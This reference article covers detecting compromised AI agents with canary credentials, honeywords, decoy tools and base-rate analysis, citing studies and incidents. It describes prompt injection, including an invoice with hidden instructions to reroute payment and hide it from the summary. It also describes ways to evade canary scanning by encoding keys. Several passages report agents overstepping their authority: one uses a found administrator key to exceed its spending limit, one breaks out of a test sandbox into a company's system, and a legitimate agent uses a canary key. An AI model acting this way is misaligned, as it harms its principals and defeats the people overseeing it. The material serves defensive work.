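# Detecting compromised AI agents with canary credentials, confused-deputy checks and cross-agent correlation

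## What counts as a compromised agent, and why is it hard to spot?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a bank's payment service. A tool call is a request the agent sends to a tool, together with the request's arguments. Most tool calls need a credential, a secret or token such as an API key that proves a right to use the service. The agent's principal is the person or system it acts for. An agent is compromised when its credentials or actions serve a purpose its principal did not authorise, whatever the cause.

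*Honeypots for AI Agents*, an essay by a network-security engineer, uses "compromised" more narrowly, for agents whose model or supporting software an attacker has tampered with. It treats an agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions as a separate case. The distinction matters for repairing the agent but helps less with detection, because a fraudulent payment looks much the same whichever the cause.

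### The invoice agent

A hypothetical company runs 200 agents, one of which handles invoices. This agent can read the accounts department's mail, query a database of suppliers and their bank details, and order payments, and it holds a credential for each of these services. Its principal is the head of accounts, who has told it to pay any invoice that matches a purchase order, up to €10,000. The agent's task context is this task, who set it, and the data and limits that go with it. In a normal session (one continuous run of the agent), it opens an invoice, looks up the supplier, checks the amount against the order and sends the payment.

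Companies already use agents this way. Okta's *AI agents in the enterprise* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells identity software, lists invoice processing and payment approval among agents' jobs, and warns that nobody can recall a wire transfer. An alarm that arrives an hour late may stop the next payment but can't recover the first.

### Four kinds of misuse

The simplest misuse is key theft. An outsider obtains the invoice agent's payment key and uses it to order payments directly, while the agent carries on as usual. Attackers now use their own agents to find such keys. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that, since August 2026, attackers tracked by Microsoft have used ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated security testing, to search the code-sharing site GitHub for leaked secrets. Their agents then used the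 secrets that still worked to enter companies' cloud accounts. One agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes.

Attackers also target tools that store keys for many customers. On 16 October 2026, attackers breached the console where OpenCode, an AI coding tool, manages its users' keys for AI providers. The breach may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reported that some users found unauthorised charges ranging from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000.

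In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them, so the attacker doesn't need to steal a key. For example, an invoice might include white text on a white background saying that the supplier has changed banks, that payment should go to a new account, and that the agent should leave this out of its summary. The language model receives its principal's instruction and the invoice text in the same context, and Okta's *AI agent attack vector* notes that many current designs can't reliably keep the two apart. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an outside source that the agent consults. The outside source has no right to direct the agent, but the agent follows the instructions in its text anyway. The agent has then become a confused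 deputy, a program that uses its own authority for a party who lacks that authority.

An attacker can compromise an agent without access to its conversation with the user, by placing text in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will later read (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, 2026). How often this works depends heavily on the test. The survey cites older benchmarks in which over 60% of attacks succeeded, but in the public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), injections embedded in legitimate-looking content succeeded in 3.4% of about 103,000 attempts. The models and attacks differed, so the gap is weak evidence that agents have become safer. A 3.4% success rate is also still too high for a company that pays invoices from strangers. If each attempt had an independent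 3.4% chance, an attacker who sent twenty doctored invoices would have an even chance of at least one working.

Overreach involves no attacker. For example, an invoice agent might try to make a €14,000 payment that exceeds its limit. While looking for why the payment failed, it finds an administrator's key in a shared folder, which the finance department's scripts use, and completes the payment with it. The head of accounts wanted the invoice paid but never authorized the agent to exceed its limit. *Honeypots for AI Agents* traces the risk to people running agents on their own machines, where an agent can open everything its user can and may conclude that a credential it finds is relevant to the job.

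Evidence for overreach is thinner than for the other attacks on a single agent, and the nearest cases do not quite match the example. Okta's *Phishing the agent* (2026) describes a test in which an agent typed its whole credential store, including a password and an API key, into a web form meant for an email address, though nobody had told it to. That agent ran on an uncensored model, and it gave away its own credentials rather than using one it had found. Help Net Security reports a case with real damage, in which an agent that a researcher was running through a security benchmark got out of its isolated test environment and broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a platform for software developers. The researcher had not meant it to go there, but had set it up to attack things.

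Task splitting spreads the harm over several agents or accounts. For example, one of the company's agents exports a list of suppliers with large open orders. A second looks up which managers are on leave. A third updates a supplier's bank details after a plausible email, and the invoice agent then pays a genuine invoice to the new account. Each step looks routine, because people in the company request exports, check who is on leave and correct bank details every day, and the payment matches a real order, so the fraud is visible only when the four steps are viewed together. An outsider can do the same with several accounts at an AI provider by asking one innocent-looking question through each.

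### Why the login check passes

Authentication establishes which account a request comes from. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, call this "necessary but insufficient", because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for what it is doing. They say the useful question is whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task, and through which delegation chain (the sequence of principals and agents through which authority passed to it).

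After a prompt injection, the invoice agent still sends its own key from its own server, so the check correctly passes. With task splitting, the check passes four times for the same reason. In the overreach example, the administrator's key is genuine and comes from a finance machine, which is an expected source for the payment service. Logging in again would not help much either. People usually authenticate at the start of each session, but an agent often authenticates once and keeps running. Okta observes that an agent with standing access to customer data keeps that access after an injection has redirected it.

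Key theft is the one case in which the wrong party holds the credential, so a login check has some chance of catching it. An ordinary API key works for whoever presents it, but the company can restrict a key to certain network addresses so that a thief can't use it from anywhere else. Many keys have no such restriction. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* relays a case from the network company Cloudflare in which attackers held an account-level token without address restrictions or rate limits. Investigators counted about 400 requests to dump databases in one hour, though Cloudflare did not confirm that any of them returned data.

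Attackers also screen stolen keys before using them. In a campaign that Amazon uncovered in the autumn of 2026, the thieves' agents tested every stolen key and graded it by whether it worked and what it could reach, according to Cybernews' *AI credential theft campaign used stolen API keys to scale*. Such a group then uses keys it already knows will work. Cancelling a key may come too late. Eurasia Review's *The Global Cloud Has A Revocation Problem* describes how an intruder who enters with one machine identity can give privileges to another or add a new credential.

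### What the logs leave out

If the login check passes, the next place to look is the log. The fraudulent payment might appear there as "14:02, invoice agent, create payment, supplier 4417, €9,400, succeeded". A legitimate payment would leave the same line, and so would a payment by a thief with the agent's key, apart from the network address if the log records one.

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) points out that standard logs and tracing tools do not record the delegation, which is the grant of authority under which an agent acts. Logs record the actor, the action, the resource and the outcome, and tracing tools add which event triggered which. Suppose the head of accounts has told the invoice agent to pay the week's invoices, and a purchasing manager has told it to settle a disputed bill. The log for that hour shows two emails read,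 one supplier looked up and one payment sent, and it would be identical whichever request the payment belonged to. Mishra and Sharad prove that when records do not encode the delegation, at least two different assignments of actions to delegations fit them. The proof is close to a matter of definition, but it means that even a skilled investigator could not establish the true assignment from those records alone. Grouping events by time or by session number gives only a guess, since one delegation can run through several sessions when an agent retries a step or hands part of the work to another agent.

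That kind of handover also leaves a gap in the record. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent A that passes a task to an agent B, which then calls an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A started the task. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that even a full history of tool calls may show that a message was sent without showing which user request authorised the recipient or which company policy allowed it. Logging everything is not a good solution, because complete logs fill up with private data and credentials that their readers don't need to see.

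Standards bodies have only begun to work on the problem. In February 2026 the US standards institute, NIST, was asking companies how they identify, authorise and audit their agents (NIST, 2026). Its proposed project would look at ways to trace each action to the agent that took it and then to the human who delegated the authority, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

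### Rare misuse and false alarms

A defender without these records can still build a detector that flags suspicious behaviour. Three numbers describe how well it works. Recall is the share of real misuse the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate activity it flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real misuse. If precision is low, people will stop reading the alarms.

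Precision depends on how rare misuse is, and people tend to forget this. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the argument in 2000 about ordinary computer networks. If *b* is the share of actions that are malicious, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose the company's 200 agents carry out 1,000,000 actions a day, 20 of them malicious. These figures and the two detectors below are invented, though Axelsson assumed the same daily volumes in his example.

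| | Broad detector | Narrow detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| True alarms a day | 19 | 10 |
| False alarms a day | about 10,000 | about 1 |
| Precision | about 0.2% | about 91% |

The broad detector is close to useless, although it sounds excellent. At five minutes an alarm, about a hundred people would need a full working day to check its output, and they would find 19 real cases. The narrow detector misses half of the malicious actions, but one person can read all of its alarms in a morning, and nearly all of them are real. For half of its alarms to be real, the broad detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 53,000 at the same recall. Axelsson similarly calculates that a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 with perfect recall gives a precision of 66%. He drew on studies of operators in power stations and factories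 to suggest that most people have stopped trusting a system by the time half of its alarms are false.

The share of malicious actions is the least certain number in this calculation, as Axelsson said of his own estimate. But even if misuse were a hundred times as common, at 2,000 actions a day, five out of six alarms from the broad detector would still be false.

Recall also depends on whether it is measured per record or per intrusion. Axelsson's 20 malicious records came from two intrusions of ten records each. A detector with an independent 50% chance of catching each record would miss a whole intrusion only about once in a thousand times, so a detector with 50% recall per record may still catch most intrusions. Real detectors rarely do this well, because whatever hides one step of an intrusion tends to hide the next, and a fraudulent payment may be a single action, which leaves only one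 chance to catch it.

Agents make a low false-positive rate harder to achieve. Anomaly detection, a classic approach, flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. Mishra and Sharad point out that an agent may take a different sequence of steps each time it receives the same request, so unusual behaviour is part of its normal work. The methods in the rest of this reference look for more specific signals. Canary credentials detect the use of a decoy secret that no legitimate work needs. Mismatch checks detect actions that do not fit their stated principal and task. Cross-agent correlation detects patterns that appear only in the combined records of several agents, sessions or accounts.

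## How does a canary credential raise an alarm?

No legitimate work needs a canary credential, so anyone who uses one has either stolen it or searched somewhere they had no reason to. A defender can treat a single use as an alarm without first defining normal behaviour, and false alarms should be rare.

### Honeytokens and honeywords

Canary credentials are a kind of honeytoken, which is data planted only to reveal whoever touches it. The word "honeytoken" dates from February 2003. Security researchers already ran honeypots, decoy computers that attract intruders, and Augusto Paes de Barros proposed on a mailing list doing the same with accounts and documents. In his reply, *Protocol Anomaly Detection IDS*, Spitzner (2003) suggested putting a unique tracking number in a fake payroll document and watching the network for it.

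Symantec's *Honeytokens* (July 2003) gives more examples. A hospital adds a record for a nonexistent patient called John F. Kennedy, and any employee who opens it is probably prying. A company plants an email containing a login for a decoy server in its finance director's mailbox. If each executive's mailbox holds a different login, the one an intruder tries shows whose mail they have been reading. The article also warns that the person who triggers an alarm may just be a confused employee, so an alarm is a reason to investigate and doesn't prove malice.

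Ten years later, Juels and Rivest (2013), in *Honeywords*, used decoys to expose stolen password files. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled form that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. A thief who copies the file can still hash guesses until one matches, then log in as the user. Juels and Rivest proposed storing 20 hashes for each user, one of the real password and 19 of invented passwords called honeywords. A separate, well-defended server called the honeychecker stores only the position of the real hash, say position 7.

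When someone logs in, the website hashes the password they typed and looks for the hash in the user's list. If it matches nothing, the person has mistyped or is guessing. If it matches position 7, the login succeeds. If it matches position 12, the honeychecker raises an alarm. The user has never seen that password, so it almost certainly came from the stolen file.

If the honeywords look just like real passwords, a thief who has cracked all 20 of an account's hashes has a 5% chance of choosing the right one and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. A thief who tries this on three accounts has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of going unnoticed. Juels and Rivest argue that even a 25% chance of detection at each login would expose anyone abusing a stolen file on a large scale. They assume the thief takes the file and leaves. An intruder who stays inside the system can see real passwords as they arrive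 and doesn't need to guess.

### A canary cloud key, step by step

The same idea works for the keys that agents carry. A key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, is a good example because AWS logs most actions taken with its customers' keys. *Deploying effective canary AWS credentials*, a guide from Tracebit, a firm that works on canaries, covers the technical details.

The defender first creates a new AWS identity and issues it a key that grants no access to resources. Tracebit recommends adding a rule that explicitly denies everything, because another resource's policy may let the identity in even if its own list of permissions is empty. The key can still make one request that AWS does not let customers block, GetCallerIdentity, which returns the identity that a key belongs to. This request is harmless, and thieves can use it to check whether a stolen key works, so it makes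 a good trigger for the alarm.

The defender then places the key where a thief would look but staff and ordinary software would not. Each location gets its own key, and the defender records each key's location in a table. At the hypothetical company with 200 agents, one row might read "key ending 7QX2, invoice agent's server, backup credentials file, placed 3 September". Tracebit advises against putting sensitive details in the identity's name, because anyone who holds the key can read the name.

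When someone uses the key, AWS records the request in an activity log called CloudTrail. A monitoring program detects the canary's identity there and sends an alert with the time and the network address. The defender looks up the key in the table, finds the place that leaked it, and treats every real credential kept there as stolen.

*AWS API Keys Canarytoken*, the documentation for a widely used canary from the decoy company Thinkst, gives a delay of 2 to 30 minutes before the alert arrives, because the record must first pass through Amazon's logging system. An attacker as fast as the ARTEX agent, which was stealing data within five minutes, may do damage with the real keys from the same file before the alert arrives.

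CloudTrail also misses some requests. By default, for example, it does not record when someone reads a stored file, so a thief could test a key that way without appearing in the log. However, AWS separately records when each permanent key was last used. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a program that regularly compares this time with the log and raises an alarm if the key was used more recently than the log shows. The separate record includes little beyond the time, service and region, but it shows that someone has the key.

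AWS offers no such note for temporary keys, which expire within 36 hours. But their short life helps investigators date a theft. If a temporary canary raises an alarm, it was stolen within the past 36 hours, whereas a permanent key planted two years ago could have leaked at any time since.

### Alarms on use and on appearance

The alarms described so far fire on use, when someone presents the key to a service, as with the finance director's fake login. An alarm can also fire on appearance, when the key's text turns up where it shouldn't, such as in an agent's reply, the arguments of a tool call or traffic leaving the network. Spitzner's tracking number works this way.

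Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice for the invoice agent to email its credentials file to an outside address. A program that scans outgoing tool calls can find the canary credential in the email and block it. Without the scan, the company learns of the theft only when the recipient tries to use the canary, which might be weeks later or never.

Scanning for the canary is faster than waiting for someone to use it, but easier to evade. The attacker can tell the agent to write the key backwards or in Base64, a standard way of representing data in different characters, so that an exact text match misses it. These tricks don't evade an alarm on use, because the attacker has to restore the original key before a service will accept it. The canary's appearance also has more innocent explanations than its use. For example, an agent might quote it when summarising a configuration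 file for its principal.

How the defender makes the decoy depends on whether the alarm should go off when the credential appears somewhere or when someone tries to use it. A string that only looks like an AWS key can raise an alarm when it appears. If someone tries to use it, AWS will reject it like any mistyped key and record nothing in the defender's log, because AWS never issued it. To detect use, the defender needs a key that the service recognises or a decoy service that the defender runs.

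*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) applies the same distinction to decoy tools. Its detector has a list of names of tools that no agent has reason to call. It reports an attack with a confidence of 0.95 if one of these names appears in the text it scans, and 1.0 if the agent has actually called the tool. The designers fixed these values in advance, so the values don't measure how often such alarms are right.

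### Where to put canaries

Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends placing canaries where attackers expect something valuable and legitimate users rarely look. On an agent's server, that could be an old-looking copy of the credentials file, or an unused profile labelled "backup" inside the real file. Some malware targets the standard AWS credentials file, so a canary there has a good chance of being stolen. On an engineer's machine, the canary should not be the default profile, because the engineer's own commands would trigger it.

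Build pipelines, the automated systems that test and package a company's code, are another common target. They hold keys as environment variables, named values that programs in the same job can read, so a malicious component in the job can copy all the keys at once, including the canary. Tracebit notes that canary AWS keys revealed the breach of CircleCI, which runs build pipelines for other companies. Tracebit suggests issuing a separate canary for each build, so that an alarm points to the job that leaked it.

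Defenders can also plant decoy tools for agents. MCP (the Model Context Protocol) is a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A configuration file lists the available MCP servers, and the agent's software connects to a server, requests a list of its tools, and may then call one. Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!* presents a decoy MCP server whose tools appear to hand out credentials for other services. Its owner can set it to raise an alarm either on any connection or only on a tool call.

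Thinkst recommends that companies that do not use MCP raise an alarm on any connection, since nothing of theirs should ever contact the server. At a company that does use MCP, the agents' software may routinely connect to every server on its list and fetch the tools. That company should raise an alarm only when a tool is called, and leave the decoy entry disabled in its own configuration. A call is also better evidence of intent, because someone has chosen a tool advertised as providing credentials. The alert gives the network address and the name of the tool. An agent can still reach the decoy when MCP is switched off. In Thinkst's demonstration, a coding agent did so with ordinary web requests.

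Poor placement causes false alarms. Automated scanners look for keys in public code and test the ones they find, so Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), an account by a company that makes monitoring software, advises limiting canaries in public repositories. Zeltser finds that decoy web links cause the most false alarms, because people click on them and indexing programs follow them. A company's own security tools can also trigger canaries. Thinkst's *Why am I seeing this note?* explains that TruffleHog, an open-source program that searches for leaked secrets, does this by testing the keys it finds. Thinkst marks alerts that appear to come from TruffleHog.

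Staff also set off canaries by accident. A handful of Grafana Labs employees did so while exploring systems before the company had announced the canaries, and the security team resolved each case by asking the employee about it. Announcing the canaries makes such accidents rarer, but it also warns any dishonest employee.

### The intrusion at Grafana Labs

On Saturday 26 April 2025, one of the thousands of canaries that Grafana Labs had spread through its code and systems raised an alarm. According to Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2025), the company had recently enabled an automated job on GitHub that an outsider could exploit to run code with access to the company's secrets. An intruder copied a repository, added a command that collected the secrets into an encrypted file, and deleted the copy to hide the attack. The intruder then used one of the stolen credentials to repeat the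 attack on four private repositories.

The intruder ran the collected keys through TruffleHog to find out which ones worked. For AWS keys, TruffleHog sends the harmless GetCallerIdentity request. At least one of the keys was a canary, and the security team received an alert on Slack. Grafana Labs had set up organisation-wide canaries to reveal a break-in to any repository, and a separate canary for each repository to show which one was affected. The alert led the team to the point of entry. The company disabled the affected jobs and replaced the exposed credentials, and its investigation found no altered code and no access to customer data.

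Grafana Labs believes that the intruder meant to keep the stolen tokens for later, and it cites a report by the security firm Mandiant that puts the average gap between stealing a credential and exploiting it at 11 days. The intruder revealed the theft early by checking whether the stolen credentials worked. Anyone who tests every stolen key, as the thieves in the Amazon campaign did, will set off every live canary they fail to recognise. The account comes from Grafana Labs itself and does not mention AI agents, but agents' keys are often stored in the same files and pipelines.

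The same company fared worse a year later, when malicious code from a compromised open-source package leaked credentials from its build systems on 11 May 2026. Grafana Labs detected the activity and replaced the credentials it believed to be affected, but missed one. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), intruders began copying the company's repositories with that credential on 14 May. The security team learned of this about 43 hours later, from a ransom demand. The review mentions no canary alarm. A canary credential can't detect a thief who already has a working credential and never tries another.

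### Making decoys that look real

Grafana Labs' canaries worked in 2025 partly because the company had paid for a version that TruffleHog could not recognise. An AWS key's identifier encodes the number of the account that issued it, which anyone can decode without contacting AWS. Ayrey (2024), in *TruffleHog Now Detects AWS Canaries without setting them off*, describes how his company used this to list the accounts behind Thinkst's free canaries, so that TruffleHog can now label keys from those accounts as decoys without testing them. The technique does not work on Thinkst's paid and self-hosted canaries.

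A careful thief can also check whether a key's account matches the other keys in the same file. Tracebit suggests issuing canaries from an account the company owns to make them more plausible. Even then, a single permanent key among temporary ones on an engineer's laptop would look odd.

The text around the key also has to be convincing, and writing it by hand is slow. Reti, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!*, had language models write seven kinds of honeytoken, including configuration files, logs and honeywords (decoy passwords). An attack picked out the real password 15.15% of the time when GPT-3.5 wrote the honeywords, compared with 29.29% when they came from Juels and Rivest's methods.

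Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, instead builds decoys from a company's own vocabulary, such as its domain, its services and its database names. An AWS key for a payments company would come with an account name that refers to its payments service, where a template would just use "admin". Weinberg generated 32 decoys this way and 32 from templates, and gave each a believability score between 0 and 1:

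*B* = 0.2 × format + 0.3 × fit with the organisation + 0.2 × statistical normality + 0.3 × human acceptance

The PHANTOM decoys averaged 0.778 and the templates 0.576, but this is weak evidence that the decoys would fool a thief. No people took part in the test. Instead, a formula calculated "human acceptance", with more than half of its weight given to how well a decoy fits the organisation, so fit counts twice. The fit score rises when a decoy contains the company's domain and service names, which PHANTOM inserts. A second test, which measured detection, used simulated scanners. Matching decoys to their surroundings is sensible, but Weinberg's results mainly show that the generator works as he designed it to.

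### How many canaries are enough?

If a thief can't tell decoys from real keys, the chance of catching the thief depends on how many there are of each. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for this. Suppose an attacker can see *m* real credentials and *k* canaries, and picks one at random. If β is the miss rate, the chance that the detector overlooks a canary that the attacker has taken, then

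chance of detection = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

If an attacker picks one key at random from three real keys and nine canaries, and the alarm misses 1% of canary uses, the chance of an alarm is 9/12 × 0.99, or about 74%. Juels and Rivest's 95% is the same calculation with one real password, 19 honeywords and no misses.

The chance of touching a canary rises quickly if the attacker takes more than one key. Of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve keys, only three consist entirely of real keys, so the chance of touching at least one canary is 1 − 3/66, or about 95%. The 1% miss rate barely changes this. The table shows the chance of touching a canary when there are three real keys.

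| Canaries | Attacker picks one key | Attacker picks two keys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
| 9 | 75% | 95% |
| 27 | 90% | 99% |
| 57 | 95% | 99.8% |

Against an attacker who takes a single key, going from 75% to 95% requires 48 more canaries, and a file with 57 spare keys would look suspicious. Removing real keys is more effective. If the software that runs the tools holds all the real credentials and the language model has access only to canaries, *m* is zero and the formula gives 99%.

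Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption, not a security theorem, because it assumes the attacker picks keys at random. If the invoice agent's configuration file lists one key beside the payment service's address and nine others with no explanation, the attacker will take the key with the address. The chance of touching a canary then falls from 75% to zero. A second pick doesn't raise that chance if the file also shows what the other real keys are for.

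### Testing canaries in an agent's context

Chauhan and Revankar also built a prototype that puts canaries into the text that the language model reads. It is meant to detect attacks in which hidden instructions make the agent reveal credentials in its reply, so it raises an alarm when a canary appears in the reply.

The prototype makes canaries by counting how often each character follows another in real credentials of a given format, then generating new strings with similar patterns. It adds random noise to the counts so that no single real credential has much influence on them. This limits what the generator can reveal about the real credentials, but does not guarantee that the canaries look genuine. Chauhan and Revankar checked the canaries with several statistical tests and a small neural network, but report no scores.

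The detector then scores each of the agent's outputs for how much it looks like a leaked canary. To calibrate the alarm threshold, the researchers score a set of harmless outputs and set the threshold so that only a small, chosen share of them would exceed it. This removes guesswork as long as later harmless outputs resemble the calibration set, but an attacker or a change in the agent's work can make them differ.

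In a small set of scenarios, the prototype caught 99% of leaked canaries. On a broader mix of single-turn attacks from public prompt-injection benchmarks, canary text detection alone caught only 30%, but that figure also counts attacks that never produced a recognisable canary. Chauhan and Revankar found that text detectors in general did worse when the attacker asked for the secret in an encoded form.

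The canary detector raised no false alarms on the 1,000 benign prompts, but a test of this size can't rule out a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day at a company whose agents carry out a million actions a day. Combining the canaries with a filter on incoming text raised detection to 82%, but the combination also flagged 15% of legitimate prompts. Adding a probe that reads the model's internal activations before it writes anything raised detection to 94%, but the probe needs access that providers of closed models don't give.

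Canaries were much worse at catching slow leaks. The researchers wrote 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns each, in which an attacker drew out a secret in four to eight small pieces. A honeytoken detector caught three of the 50 (6%). If the agent gives away a few characters at a time, no single reply contains the whole canary for the detector to match.

An alternative, cumulative scoring, caught 90% of attacks and blocked no legitimate conversations. A trained model estimates how much each reply reveals about the secret. The system adds up these estimates and blocks the reply once the total reaches a set limit. The attacks it missed came early in conversations that ended before the total was high enough. An attacker could also reset the total by starting a new conversation, unless the system keeps totals between sessions.

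The gap between 6% and 90% is convincing for these conversations, but the test is small and the researchers wrote it themselves. With 50 conversations, the true rate for cumulative scoring on similar attacks could be from about 79% to 96%. Real attackers may also leak secrets in ways the synthetic conversations don't include.

A more serious limit for agents is that the prototype checks only the agent's written replies, not the arguments of its tool calls. Agents mostly use credentials in those arguments, and an attacker can extract credentials through them too. If the invoice agent followed an instruction in a doctored invoice to copy a key into a payment's reference field, the key would reach the attacker's bank statement without appearing in a reply. Chauhan and Revankar recommend running the same canary checks on the arguments before each tool call goes out.

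## Do AI agents take the bait?

The case for canaries rests on the assumption that only an intruder will touch a decoy. AI agents could undermine that case. An attacking agent may find a real key first and never touch the decoy, and a legitimate agent may pick up the decoy because it looks useful for the job. In 2026, several groups tested this by running agents on systems with planted decoys.

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) reports four small studies, all of which used a mock web service that exports invented records to any program that presents the right key.

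### Decoys that an attacker can skip

In the first study, the service had a debug page that leaked the real key. Ghifiardi planted decoys elsewhere, including a backup file containing a canary key and an old internal interface mentioned in the service's public listings. In a second version, the old interface also produced an endless series of further leads.

The attacker was an agent running on a language model with 9.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single local machine. It attacked each version once and never requested a decoy. Both times it took six requests and about a minute to open the debug page, read the real key and export the records.

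In its one attack on the service without decoys, the agent found the key but failed because it tried the wrong addresses for the export until its three minutes ran out. The two successful sessions used the same random seed and produced identical counts of requests and text, so they are probably closer to one observation than two. They show that an agent can skip decoys if a real key is easier to reach, but not how often agents do so.

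### A canary in place of the leak

In the second study, Ghifiardi moved the bait to the debug page itself. A gateway, a program that screens requests before they reach the service, checked each one for the canary key. If a client (any program sending requests) used that key, the gateway blocked that client for 15 minutes, even if it then sent a valid key. A smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked the service in 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions.

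| Condition | What the debug page returned | Sessions with a real export | Sessions in which the gateway cut the attacker off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | A "not found" error | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened plus canary | A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Each baseline session had a matching session under each of the other two conditions, with the same task and random seed. In all 20 pairs of baseline and canary sessions, the agent exported the records at baseline but failed to export them when the service had a canary. If the defence made no difference, then in any pair with differing outcomes, either session would be equally likely to be the successful one. The chance of all 20 pairs differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 2 in a million. The hardened service and the one with a canary had the same outcome in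 every pair.

Ghifiardi concludes that hardening prevented the exports and that the canary added detection. The conclusion about prevention follows almost directly from the design, because removing the leak closed the only known way to the records and left the canary nothing to prevent. A canary might prevent harm in a system with a second weakness that the defender has not found, because the gateway could cut the attacker off before they found it. This study had no second weakness, so it could not test that. Seeing no exports in 20 sessions is also consistent with a true success rate of up to 16%.

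The 19 cut-offs out of 20 are good evidence that a small model will use a key it finds, but not that it would have found the key unaided, because the task told the agent where to look. In the one exception, the agent read the canary but presented a different key, which the service did not recognise, then spent its remaining turns requesting a nonexistent page.

### From alarm to cut-off in a third of a second

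A canary AWS key can take up to half an hour to raise an alarm, but a defender who runs the decoy service can react much faster. In the third study, which ran on a Google Cloud machine, Ghifiardi used a decoy login page run by OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot program. The attacking client held a valid key for the real service, so only the alarm could stop it.

The client used the service successfully, then logged in to the decoy. The gateway cut the client off 13 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login. The first refused export came at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. A separate legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests afterwards. The gateway also rejected a forged alarm and a replayed one. This matters because an attacker who could fake alarms could lock out legitimate clients.

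A program ran these checks in a fixed order, so the study tests the detection mechanism but does not show what an agent would choose to do. The 303 milliseconds is a single measurement on a system with almost no traffic. An earlier version of the gateway took 266 milliseconds.

### The legitimate agent that used the canary

The fourth study tested groups of agents against the gateway. Each group included one legitimate agent with its own valid key. Ghifiardi ran the study four times, once with scripts and three times with language models.

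In the run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the gateway cut off five of the six agents, including the legitimate one. That agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened the debug page, found the canary and used that instead. In the two runs with the larger model, the legitimate agent did not use the canary. It saw the canary in one run and ran out of time in the other.

The attackers' results in these runs are hard to interpret. In one run, three of the five attacking agents used the canary between 39 and 59 seconds after the debug page served it. The gateway immediately cut off each one and refused its later requests, without affecting the other agents' access. But no agent in that run could have exported anything, because all 90 export requests went to an address that did not exist. In another run, six agents shared one slow machine and hit their time limit before the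 defence took any action.

Ghifiardi counts the legitimate agent's use of the canary as a false alarm, which is correct if the company only wants to find intruders. If the company also wants to catch agents that exceed their authority, the alarm was valid, because nobody had authorised the agent to use a key from a debug page. The invoice agent that finished a payment with an administrator's key behaved in the same way, with worse consequences because the key raised its spending limit.

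Legitimate agents also read canaries in real companies. Smith (2026) reports in *New Features*, a product announcement from the canary firm Tracebit, that coding agents on engineers' laptops read everything they can reach, including canaries. Customers want to know whether a developer's agent or an attacker's set off an alarm. Tracebit's product labels alarms from approved agents and configures those agents to avoid canaries.

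This should reduce false alarms, but it also makes canaries less reliable for detecting compromised agents. An approved agent keeps its label even if it follows a hidden instruction, so the label doesn't show that the agent is safe. An agent that has learned to avoid canaries may also keep avoiding them after an attacker has redirected it, in which case the canaries won't reveal the compromise.

Nobody has yet measured how often legitimate sessions use canaries, but at scale even a low rate would cause many false alarms. If the company's 200 agents run 10,000 sessions a day and one legitimate session in a thousand uses a canary, there will be ten false alarms a day. If a real intruder sets off a canary once a week, only about one alarm in 70 is real. These false alarms are easier to fix than most, because each can be traced to a particular canary and usually a particular agent. If the same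 agent keeps using the same canary, the company can move the canary or correct the agent's instructions.

Ghifiardi, an independent researcher, tested two small models on one invented service and warns that the results may not apply to larger models. The code and logs are public, so others can repeat the studies.

### Frontier models in Tracebit's cloud tests

Tracebit has tested much stronger models. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) summarises a June 2026 test in which ten leading models attacked an AWS practice environment 951 times. The agents took an average of 14 minutes to gain administrator rights. In 95.9% of the runs that got that far (not of all 951), the agent set off a canary before its first critical action, with a median warning of 8 minutes. According to Smith, the median agent first touched a canary in under two minutes.

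Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026), a working paper from July, describes the firm's test environment in more detail. The environment is an AWS account with about 300 resources, built to look like a company's production systems and deliberately misconfigured to open ten routes of attack. The agent starts with a low-privilege key and instructions to act as a security tester, explore the whole environment, do as much as it can without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. The July test used five models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek 4 Pro.

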